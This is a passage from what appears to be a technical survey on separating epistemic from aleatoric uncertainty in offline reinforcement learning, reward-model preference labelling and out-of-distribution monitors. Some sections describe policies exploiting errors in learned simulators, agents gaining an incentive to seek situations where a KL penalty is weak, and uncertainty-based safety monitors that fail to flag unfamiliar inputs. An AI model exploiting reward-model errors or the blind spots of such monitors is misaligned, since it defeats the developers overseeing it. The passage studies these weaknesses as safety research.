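MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trains a similar ensemble on a fixed dataset, then lets a policy practise in the simulated world. To stop the policy from exploiting errors in the simulation, it changes the reward to

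reward − λ × u(state, action)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the theory, u must be at least the distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one. With a suitable λ, a policy's return in the penalised simulation then can't exceed its true return, so a policy that does well there also does well in reality.

The true distribution is unknown, so the practical version takes the size of the standard deviations that each network in the ensemble predicts and uses the largest. This is a learned estimate of noise, and it leaves out disagreement between the networks about the mean. Yu, Thomas and colleagues say they wanted an estimator that captures both kinds of uncertainty, and acknowledge that this one has no theoretical guarantee.

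Later descriptions of MOPO conflict over whether its penalty is epistemic or aleatoric. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic and based on disagreement. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, label the original penalty "Max Aleatoric", and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) also classifies it as aleatoric. MOPO's formula supports the aleatoric label. Some newer variants do penalise ignorance, including the robotics method in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025).

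### MOReL penalises disagreement

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar method developed at the same time. It trains four networks to predict the next state and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and earns a low reward. Below the threshold there is no penalty.

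The table shows how the two measures differ when four networks predict a robot's next position.

| Predicted position | Predicted standard deviation | MOPO's u | MOReL's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10, 15 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15 |

Networks that have learned that the outcome is noisy could produce the top row. In the bottom row, their predictions disagree, but MOPO would hardly penalise the action because each network predicts little noise.

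MOPO can still work on the usual benchmarks because they involve almost no chance. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the simulated robots follow deterministic rules. When a network predicts a large variance for such a robot, it does so because its own predictions tend to be inaccurate, so the supposed noise estimate partly measures ignorance. In a world with real randomness, the same penalty would also discourage actions whose outcome probabilities the model estimates well.

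### Which penalty tracks the model's errors?

Lu and colleagues compared penalties calculated from the same type of ensemble on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and HalfCheetah. They tested the penalties on data that other policies had collected and on episodes from policies that had learned to exploit the simulation. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the model's true error.

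| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | Hopper, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The total standard deviation, which combines both kinds of uncertainty, did best, but the differences were small, as we would expect if the predicted noise mostly reflects ignorance. Lu and colleagues point out that offline research with learned models had used only deterministic environments, so we can't tell from these results which penalty would work best where chance matters. On HalfCheetah, all three penalties were also less accurate for policies that exploit the learned model, which is where accurate penalties are needed most.

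Lu and colleagues then used an automatic search to choose a penalty and its settings for each of 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. The search chose the total standard deviation or variance nine times, MOPO's penalty three times and MOReL's never. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the average score was 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with its original range of settings. Much of this gain may come from other changes, since the search also set the penalty's weight, the number of networks and the length of the simulated episodes.

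Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64.4 for MOReL on D4RL, against 36.6 for MOPO. Lu and colleagues note that the MOReL scores come from a later version of the benchmark with better data, so the gap is not clear evidence for penalising disagreement.

MOPO sometimes fails severely. On a Hopper dataset that includes expert behaviour, it scored 23.7, while imitating the data scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also says that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the dataset contains it. But simulated practice can produce behaviour that imitation can't. Given recordings of HalfCheetah running and a new reward for jumping, MOPO averaged a return of 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best episode in the data.

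A penalty cannot make up for data that contains no good behaviour. Kidambi and colleagues used MOReL to train a policy to control a four-legged robot. The learned policy scored 3,663 when the data came from a partly trained policy, but 1,001 when the same amount of data came from a random policy.

### Conservative Q-learning penalises rare actions

Kumar and colleagues' method needs neither a model of the environment nor an uncertainty estimate. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, adds a term to the usual training loss:

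α × (average Q-value of the policy's actions − average Q-value of the actions in the data)

Minimising this term lowers the Q-values of actions that the policy favours and raises those of actions that the data contain. If the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as the data, the two effects cancel. Otherwise, leaving aside sampling error and later steps, the estimated value of a state falls by

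α × Σ π(a) × (π(a)/d(a) − 1)

where π(a) is the policy's probability of action a and d(a) is the action's share of the data in that state.

With 1,000 trials of A and four of B, CQL lowers the estimated value of a policy that always takes A by 0.004α, and that of a policy that always takes B by about 250α. The penalties would be the same with a million trials of A and 4,000 of B, although the standard error of B's average would then be only 0.08. CQL penalises an action for being rare relative to the alternatives, even when there are enough trials to estimate its value well. Kumar and colleagues prove that the α needed to keep the estimate below the true value shrinks as the data grow, so the penalty accounts for sample size only if developers adjust α accordingly.

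CQL uses no ensemble, so its penalty doesn't disappear when overconfident networks agree with one another. It is also easy to add to existing algorithms, and Kumar and colleagues report that it often earned two to five times the return of earlier methods. But staying close to the data helps less when much of the data is bad. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random behaviour on two tasks and found that CQL's performance fell as the random share rose.

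### Predicting the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning replaces each Q-value with a probability distribution over the total reward, or return. If an action leads to a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, a Q-value records only the average of 5, while a distributional method learns both outcomes. A risk-averse agent can then choose actions by a low quantile of their return distributions.

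This captures chance but not ignorance. Suppose the four trials of B returned 0, 3, 9 and 12. A method that fits the data perfectly would give each value a probability of 25%. It would make the same prediction after 1,000 trials split equally among the four values, so the prediction doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Chua and colleagues make the same point about networks that predict a distribution over next states. Such a network captures noise, but capturing ignorance about the distribution itself requires something more, such as an ensemble. With an ensemble of distributional learners, a developer could penalise only their disagreement about B's average return.

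### Pricing the two risks separately

Depeweg and colleagues let the developer set a price for each kind of uncertainty. Their method chooses a policy that minimises

expected cost + sum over time steps of √(w_e² × epistemic variance + w_a² × aleatoric variance)

where w_e is the weight on ignorance and w_a the weight on chance. With rewards in place of costs, the second term is subtracted, and the formula reproduces both scores from the table of three actions. Setting w_e = 2 and w_a = 0 gives 4.7 for A and 1.0 for B. Setting w_e = 0 and w_a = 0.5 gives 2.5 and 3.5.

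If the true environment is plausible under the posterior, the epistemic variance equals the expected squared gap between the model's predicted cost and the cost the policy will actually incur. Penalising this variance should therefore favour policies whose performance the model can predict.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the criterion on two simulated systems, using data from policies that had explored little. On an industrial control task, policies trained without regard to either risk performed well in the model but poorly in reality. Penalising ignorance alone gave the best trade-offs between real performance and this gap, and adding a penalty on chance made them worse. For a wind turbine, a weight of 7.5 on chance gave the best results, since turbulence strongly affects performance in the noisy states. One fixed weight for total uncertainty would not have suited both systems.

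The criterion depends on an accurate split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) studies the same type of network, in which different combinations of weights and hidden noise can explain the data equally well. With one common approximation to the posterior, the network reproduced its training data well but split the uncertainty inaccurately. A developer could then choose the right penalty for each kind of uncertainty but apply it to the wrong one.

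### An agent that defers to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply pessimism to whole models of the world. Their idealised agent has a posterior over many world-models. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

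Suppose an agent has three world-models, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. An untried action would earn 10 in the first, 8 in the second and −100 in the third, while a familiar action earns 5 in every model. The untried action has the higher average reward, 8.7. With a threshold of 95%, the agent ignores the least likely model, values the untried action at 8, the lower of the two remaining rewards, and takes it. With a threshold of 99.5%, it includes all three models, values the untried action at −100 and chooses the familiar one. Within each world-model the agent uses expected reward, so it is cautious about not knowing which model is right but not about chance within a model.

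A pessimistic agent would explore very little, so at any step it may defer to a mentor, who can be a person or a policy known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring falls towards 0. They also prove, under an assumption about the set of world-models, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause certain events that have never happened before. For any world-model, there is another that makes the same predictions until such an event and predicts the lowest possible rewards afterwards. Both fit past data equally well, so a pessimistic enough agent has to take the second into account.

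One objection is that the agent would also avoid unprecedented events that are good. The mentor can reduce this problem by causing a beneficial event first, which gives the agent evidence about its effects. Another objection is that nobody could compute the posterior over so many world-models. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as a formal solution to a problem that would be hard even with unlimited computing power, so it is a standard for practical methods to approximate.

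### Where a KL penalty weakens

The reference model in a KL penalty was usually first trained to imitate human text. Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a policy close to such a model is less safe than keeping it close to the people the model imitates.

An ideal Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how a person behaves. If one hypothesis has a posterior probability of w, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that this hypothesis gives it. A policy that behaves exactly as the hypothesis predicts therefore has a KL divergence of at most log(1/w) from the imitator, however long it acts. If w is one in a million, this bound is 13.8, and with a KL coefficient β of 0.1 the total KL penalty is at most 1.4 points of reward. This holds even if the real person would never behave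 that way, in which case the policy's divergence from the real person would be infinite.

In familiar situations, the data soon make a false hypothesis so improbable that acting on it incurs a large penalty. But a hypothesis that is right about everything seen so far loses no probability, even if it is wrong about a new situation. The penalty is therefore weakest where the imitator's epistemic uncertainty is greatest, and the agent has an incentive to seek out such situations if they offer high rewards.

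Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. They summarise the rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A KL penalty for departing from the imitator is then at least as strict as one for departing from the person.

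This strictness can be a problem when the hypotheses disagree a lot, because every policy may then be far from the pessimistic imitator, and people may have to keep answering its requests for help. Cohen and colleagues accept that continuing oversight may be a significant drawback, but maintain that their approach is the right way to use a KL penalty when developers have only an approximation of the policy they trust. Their theorems concern idealised Bayesian imitators, which language models resemble only roughly, so the bound of 1.4 points doesn't apply directly to a real reference model.

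## Which comparisons are worth asking people to label?

Asking people is the most direct way to find out what they want, but their time costs money, and an expert's time costs far more. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games by having people choose between short clips of play. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

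Developers want the labels that will improve the reward model most. A label adds almost nothing if the model can already predict it. More labels also add almost nothing if people answer at random and the model has already learned that the odds are even. In active preference learning, an algorithm chooses the comparisons, and it has to distinguish this case from one where the model predicts even odds because it hasn't yet learned what people prefer.

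### Measuring what an answer would teach

The standard rule comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They look for the question whose answer y will, on average, most reduce the entropy of the posterior over the model's parameters θ:

H(θ) − average over answers of H(θ after seeing y)

Calculating this directly is slow. With 1,000 candidate comparisons and two possible answers to each, it takes 2,000 updates of the posterior, and the entropy of a distribution over many parameters is hard to estimate. But the expression equals H(θ) + H(y) − H(θ, y), where the last term is the entropy of the parameters and the answer together. This is symmetric in θ and y, so the two can change places:

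H(y) − average over θ of H(y given θ)

The result is the mutual-information term, which can be computed from the current posterior's predictions alone. For a comparison, these predictions are simple probabilities. Houlsby and colleagues call the rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

Suppose four samples from the posterior predict the probability that people will prefer the first response in each of two comparisons.

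| Comparison | Predictions of the four samples | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy of the samples | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

Choosing by total uncertainty selects A, and BALD selects B. Each of the four samples starts with a probability of 25%. If people prefer the first response in B, the two samples that predicted 0.95 rise to 37% each and the one that predicted 0.2 falls to 8%. If people prefer the second response, the first two fall to 4% each and the other rises to 57%. Either answer to A leaves all four samples at 25%.

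Houlsby and colleagues also showed that choosing a comparison is a special case of choosing an example for a yes-or-no classifier. Their model predicts a preference from the difference between two rewards, using the S-shaped curve Φ. If the expected difference is 0, the prediction is 50% however uncertain the difference is. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, a label then provides about 0.005 bits of information. At a standard deviation of 1, every preference probability is equally plausible, as with the trick coin, and a label provides 0.28 bits.

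### Questions that people can answer

Before 2019, a popular rule in robotics was volume removal, which picks the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses about a person's reward. For a choice between two movements, its score depends only on the averaged prediction, so it measures total uncertainty and would select A. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that showing someone the same movement twice gets the highest possible score. The rule had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually stopped at a different one.

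Even when the movements differ, the question can be too hard to answer. A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might ask a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık and colleagues chose questions by information gain instead, which they describe as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when answering. Identical movements then get the lowest score, 0.

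They tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm, asking each participant 15 questions of each kind. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

Information gain can also determine when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty, measured in bits, the robot should stop when no question's expected gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, B would be worth asking but A would not. Bıyık and colleagues proved that stopping then is optimal, because later questions can't be expected to provide more information than the best one available now.

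### When the estimate of ignorance is wrong

BALD depends on the quality of its posterior samples, which for neural networks usually come from an ensemble. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and asked people to label the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this "a crude approximation" and found that it performed worse than random selection on some tasks. For summaries, Gleave and Irving later found no significant benefit from selecting by disagreement.

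In Christiano and colleagues' test of selecting by disagreement, the labels came from the tasks' true rewards and had no errors, so the method couldn't gain anything from avoiding questions that people answer at random. In a separate test, reward models performed poorly if all their comparisons came from the start of training, before the agent had learned its later behaviour. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

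An ensemble can also make a useful question look like A. In the earlier example of a shared embedding that barely encodes wrong dates in a biography, every member predicts about 50%. The information gain is close to 0, so BALD gives comparisons that test the dates low priority, although people would answer them consistently.

A confident but mistaken prior causes a similar problem. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that learn first from demonstrations and then from comparisons. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug comes to people. The robot may then draw a wrong conclusion about distance from people and spend its early questions correcting it.

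Merker and colleagues detect which features the demonstrations neglected and reset the robot's beliefs about them to complete uncertainty. They keep its beliefs about the features the person taught well, and assume irrelevant objects have almost no effect. In simulations, this beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, telling participants which feature to attend to improved the learned reward further.

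### Near-duplicates and strange prompts

BALD scores each comparison separately, as if the model will be updated after every answer, but in practice developers send annotators large batches. If a batch contains B twice, BALD counts 0.36 bits for each copy, but the second answer adds only 0.22 bits because it partly repeats the first. BALD can therefore fill a whole batch with similar comparisons.

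Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found this problem in the Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving had used. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, and BALD did no better than random choice. Their own method, BAL-PM, selects the comparison with the highest value of

information gain + β × entropy of the chosen prompts

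where β is a weight. The second term is larger when the prompts are spread widely across the language model's embedding space, and BAL-PM updates it after adding each comparison to the batch. Almost every BAL-PM batch consisted entirely of distinct prompts.

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on news summaries, an unfamiliar type of text. The reduction on Reddit was about the same when the embeddings came from models with 70 and 140 billion parameters. These results are strong because real people provided the labels, but Melo and colleagues did not train a policy with the resulting reward models.

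*Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information, an older statistical tool, to measure how precisely a label would help estimate the weights of a reward model's last layer. Comparisons score well if the two responses have very different embeddings and the outcome is uncertain. The method can also score several comparisons together, so that near-duplicates add less to the total.

Melo and colleagues warn that rewarding variety could favor nonsensical prompts if they are scattered across the embedding space, because each one looks new. People would then spend time labeling prompts that no user will ever write. Disagreement can also be a sign of something trivial. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cautions that prompts on which evaluators disagree may simply lead to longer responses or ones that hit a length limit. Its experimental plan therefore includes a comparison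 group of prompts with similar average scores, selected without regard to disagreement.

### Information about what?

A label can be informative and still be of little use. Suppose two reward models score four responses to a prompt.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 5 |
| R | 1 | −1 |
| S | −1 | 1 |

The models' predictions differ most for R and S. One model predicts an 88% chance that R beats S and the other predicts 12%, so a label would provide 0.47 bits of information. A label for P and Q would provide only 0.16 bits, but it would help identify the best response, whereas both models rate R and S as poor.

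*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared rules that differ in this respect. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses, and a rule chose two for labelling. The reward model was an ensemble of ten small heads on Gemini Nano's frozen network. A larger reward model simulated the human raters, with enough randomness that two labels of the same pair would agree only 62% of the time.

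The infomax rule selects the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the ensemble, which here would be R and S. Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes the response it scores highest, then keeps drawing heads until one scores a different response highest. Here it would select P and Q.

Double Thompson sampling performed best, needing only about a tenth as many labels to match what randomly sampled pairs achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information that didn't help to find good responses. The best rule without uncertainty estimates also did much worse than double Thompson sampling. But the same simulator provided the labels and evaluated the results, so the reduction in labels may be smaller with real people.

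Melo and colleagues suggest that future work could replace BALD's measure with one that counts only information that improves predictions.

### When random choice does as well

The most extensive recent comparison reached a different conclusion about double Thompson sampling. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and used several rules to choose pairs of answers for a large language model to label. It then used each set of labels to train an assistant by direct preference optimisation and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the improvements over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

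| Rule | What it selects | Assistant, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One that could be the best and one that could be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
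| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | One response from a large model and one from a small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the assistant and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, selecting for maximum uncertainty was worse than random choice for the assistant and no better for the reward model. Double Thompson sampling was worse for both. Melikidze and colleagues explain that it often pairs two strong answers, which differ too little to provide much to learn from. Dwaracherla and colleagues, however, used their reward model to pick the best of 100 responses, which depends on telling strong answers apart.

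DeltaQwen uses no labels because it assumes that the large model's response is better. Its success with the assistant shows that a policy can learn a lot from a pair whose outcome is easy to predict. Information gain would be close to 0 for such a pair, since it measures only how much the answer would improve the reward models that select the questions. DeltaQwen's pairs were much less useful for training a reward model.

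DRTS and DeltaUCB use uncertainty estimates to find pairs of responses that may differ greatly in quality. An assistant trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs. However, new reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full original dataset, and random selection was a strong baseline.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and found no consistent advantage for active selection when a policy keeps learning from comparisons of its own latest responses. Active selection also made each cycle take about 20 times as long. It did help one small model, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed under random selection, by preventing the collapse.

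However, their result provides little evidence about BALD. The rule they tested selects prompts for which the policy's responses have high entropy, then selects pairs of responses with a large difference in implied reward. A request to suggest a name for a cat has many good answers, so the entropy is high even if the policy has learned exactly what people like.

Google DeepMind researchers report a much larger saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched standard training on 200,000. It updates both the reward model and the policy as labels arrive, adds a small bonus to each reward signal and selects comparisons using estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The saving comes from these three changes together, so it doesn't show how much the choice of comparisons contributes. The researchers also predict that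 a million labels could match a billion, but this is an extrapolation.

Some of this variation is expected, because careful selection helps more on some problems than on others. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case.

### When errors depend on the question

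Information gain also depends on assumptions about the annotators. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the question. But people may guess more often when the responses are long or technical. If annotators guess half the time on comparison B, the four predictions should be 0.725, 0.725, 0.5 and 0.35, and the gain falls from 0.36 bits to 0.08. An algorithm that doesn't account for this will select B for labeling too often and then give the answers too much weight.

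Active selection can also make harmless labelling errors harmful. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a language model judge's errors may cancel out over ordinary comparisons but not over the ones an algorithm selects. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 1 point on legal questions and underrates them by 1 point on cooking questions. With equal numbers of each, the average bias is 0. If the reward models disagree more about law, so that 80% of the selected questions are legal, the average bias towards long answers is 0.6 points.

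One remedy is to choose the annotator as well as the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes methods that ask the people whose expertise should help most. Houlsby and colleagues derived a version of BALD that counts information about only some of the model's parameters. A developer could use this version to model each annotator's reliability without choosing questions just to measure that reliability.

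### Seeking and avoiding the same uncertainty

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) notes that developers use reward-model ensembles both to select comparisons for labelling and to penalise uncertain rewards in policy training. High disagreement between the models therefore favours selecting a response for labelling but lowers its reward in training. In the earlier example of pessimism, five models scored a response 4, 4, 4, 4 and −2, and the variance penalty lowered its reward to −0.08. But a label comparing it with the response that all five models scored 2 would provide 0.42 bits of information, more than a label for comparison B.

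The opposite treatment makes sense because a label can correct the models, whereas training a policy against fixed models amplifies their errors. Neither the selection of comparisons nor the penalty detects an error that all the models share.

The two uses can also interfere with each other. A policy trained with a penalty learns to avoid responses the models disagree about. If developers then collect comparisons only from that policy's output, people rarely see those responses and the disagreement remains. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoided this by drawing candidates from the original language model throughout. They could select uncertain responses for labeling during learning, while the final system chose the response with the highest predicted reward.

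## Can epistemic uncertainty reveal inputs unlike the training data?

A deployed model will meet some out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training data. A possible safeguard is a monitor that measures epistemic uncertainty on every input. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, the monitor abstains, asks the user a question or calls in a person. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) survey such systems for language models in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*. They call fixed thresholds simple but brittle, and note that abstaining makes a system safer but less helpful.

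A monitor based on epistemic uncertainty can detect an unfamiliar input only if the hypotheses that fit the training data disagree about it. They often disagree, but they aren't guaranteed to.

### Why output entropy is a poor alarm

The cheapest signal is the entropy of the model's output, which measures total uncertainty. Four questions to a language model show the problem.

| Question | Model's answers | Entropy | Should the monitor react? |
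|---|---|---|---|
| "Name a river in Europe" | Many, all correct | High | No |
| A fact the model has learned | One, correct | Low | No |
| A fact it has not learned | Many, mostly wrong | High | Yes |
| A misconception common in its training text | One, wrong | Low | Yes |

No entropy threshold can separate the two cases that need a reaction from the two that don't. The mutual-information term helps with the river example, because ensemble members that have all learned Europe's rivers would assign similar probabilities to the possible answers. It doesn't help with the misconception if every member learned it from the same text.

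Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured both failures in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Some of these photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifiers are unsure. Output uncertainty distinguished such photographs from photographs of unknown categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 classifiers and several test sets.

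The results were worse for a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data, but over 90% of the examples from two other datasets were accepted as familiar. One of those datasets, SNLI, poses the same task, so treating its examples as familiar may do little harm.

### Does ignorance grow away from the data?

Ensembles and Bayesian networks should do better if the plausible hypotheses agree near the training data and diverge elsewhere. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a simple example where this condition fails. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, which make different predictions for every input, and data from one small region rule out one of them. The learner then has no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, even at inputs that look nothing like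 the data, because its prior allowed no other hypotheses. Its inference is correct, but its uncertainty far from the data depends on the prior.

Other priors behave as a monitor needs. One is a Gaussian process that assumes the correlation between a function's values at two inputs depends only on the distance between them:

correlation = e^(−distance² / 2l²)

where l sets how quickly the correlation fades. Take l = 1, a prior variance of 1 and a single noise-free observation at x = 0. The variance that remains at x is

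1 − e^(−x²)

This is 0 at the observation, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and almost 1 at 3. With more data, the amount subtracted from the prior variance resembles an estimate of the density of training inputs around x. Epistemic uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus that density, which is why it can flag inputs unlike the training data.

Ordinary neural networks don't come with this prior. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, because these are equivalent to Gaussian processes, which allow exact inference. In networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, the prior variance changes from input to input and the correlation doesn't depend on distance alone, so the argument about density fails. D'Angelo and Henning found similar behavior in networks of ordinary width, whose posteriors they sampled with a slow but accurate method. Two priors over the weights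 of the same network could fit the data equally well but give very different uncertainties away from it.

In D'Angelo and Henning's test on handwritten digits, an infinitely wide ReLU network was much more uncertain about one familiar digit than about one picture of clothing. They chose the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain clothing picture, so the example shows that the uncertainty ranges for the two groups overlap, but not by how much. Networks with other activation functions, such as cosine, can approximate the well-behaved Gaussian process, but the demonstrations used inputs with very few dimensions, and density estimates of this kind get much worse as dimensions are added.

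A prior that is better for prediction can even be worse for detecting unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a repeating pattern with the distance-based prior and with a prior that assumes repetition. The second prior roughly halved the error on test data, but the model's uncertainty stayed low far from the training inputs. That confidence is justified if the pattern continues. Knowledge that lets a model generalise also removes epistemic uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, so a monitor meant to flag everything new needs something other than an accurate posterior.

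### More data can weaken the signal

Li and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty can't measure how unfamiliar an input is. As the amount of familiar training data grows, a model's posterior concentrates on one set of parameters and its epistemic uncertainty approaches 0, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrated this by training a Bayesian linear layer on top of a fixed image network to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the layer became worse at detecting other objects, until it did little better than the same layer without any Bayesian treatment.

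The argument assumes that familiar data determine the parameters. If two sets of weights agree on every familiar input but disagree elsewhere, no amount of familiar data will resolve the disagreement. Such disagreement is much more limited in a linear layer on fixed features than in a large network where every weight can vary. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two quantities differ, but weaker evidence about how fast the signal fades in large models.

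In practice, estimates of epistemic uncertainty may not isolate it. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites tests in which aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones.

### Distance and density

A monitor can also use the network's internal features instead of its predictions. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance between an input's features and the average features of the nearest training class. It gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. The embedding penalty that Zhang, Ton and colleagues apply to reward models is similar.

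Distance can't distinguish new inputs from the training data if the network never learned a feature that separates them. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, and the AUROC for detecting the dogs was 0.537, barely above chance. To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, they also trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor has. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on the hardest test.

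Even when the features capture how an input differs from the training data, hundreds of irrelevant features can obscure that difference in the distance. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by over 10 points on average, but the directions that helped detect one unfamiliar dataset made others harder to detect. To choose the directions, a developer would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

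Density estimates seem more direct, since a generative model can learn how probable each input is under the training distribution. But whether an input came from somewhere else depends on a ratio:

odds of another source = prior odds × (density under the other source / density under the training source)

A model of the training data gives only the denominator of the ratio between an input's density among other inputs and its density among training inputs. Li and colleagues use an example in which training inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and the others a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs −2 and 2 have the same density under the training distribution, 0.054, so a monitor that uses only that density has to treat them alike. But if both kinds of input are equally common, −2 is about 400 times as likely to be a training input as one of the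 others, while 2 is about 7 times as likely to be one of the others.

Improving the density model doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues deliberately made a model of ImageNet features fit its training data less well, and it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

### Showing the model what unfamiliar looks like

Developers can instead train a classifier to be uncertain on unrelated examples. This improved detection of new categories in most of Li and colleagues' tests. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, such as noisy ones, because the model became uncertain about inputs it could otherwise have classified.

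Another option is to add a category for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. The network then correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in that category, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

One recommendation is to decide first whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. A hospital that buys a new scanner probably wants the classifier to keep working, so an alarm on every image from the new machine would be useless. If the scans show a disease that the classifier has no label for, it can't give the right answer, and the best it can do is raise an alarm. Pretraining on many varied categories usually helps with detection, but performance on the hardest cases improves very slowly.

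### Semantic entropy

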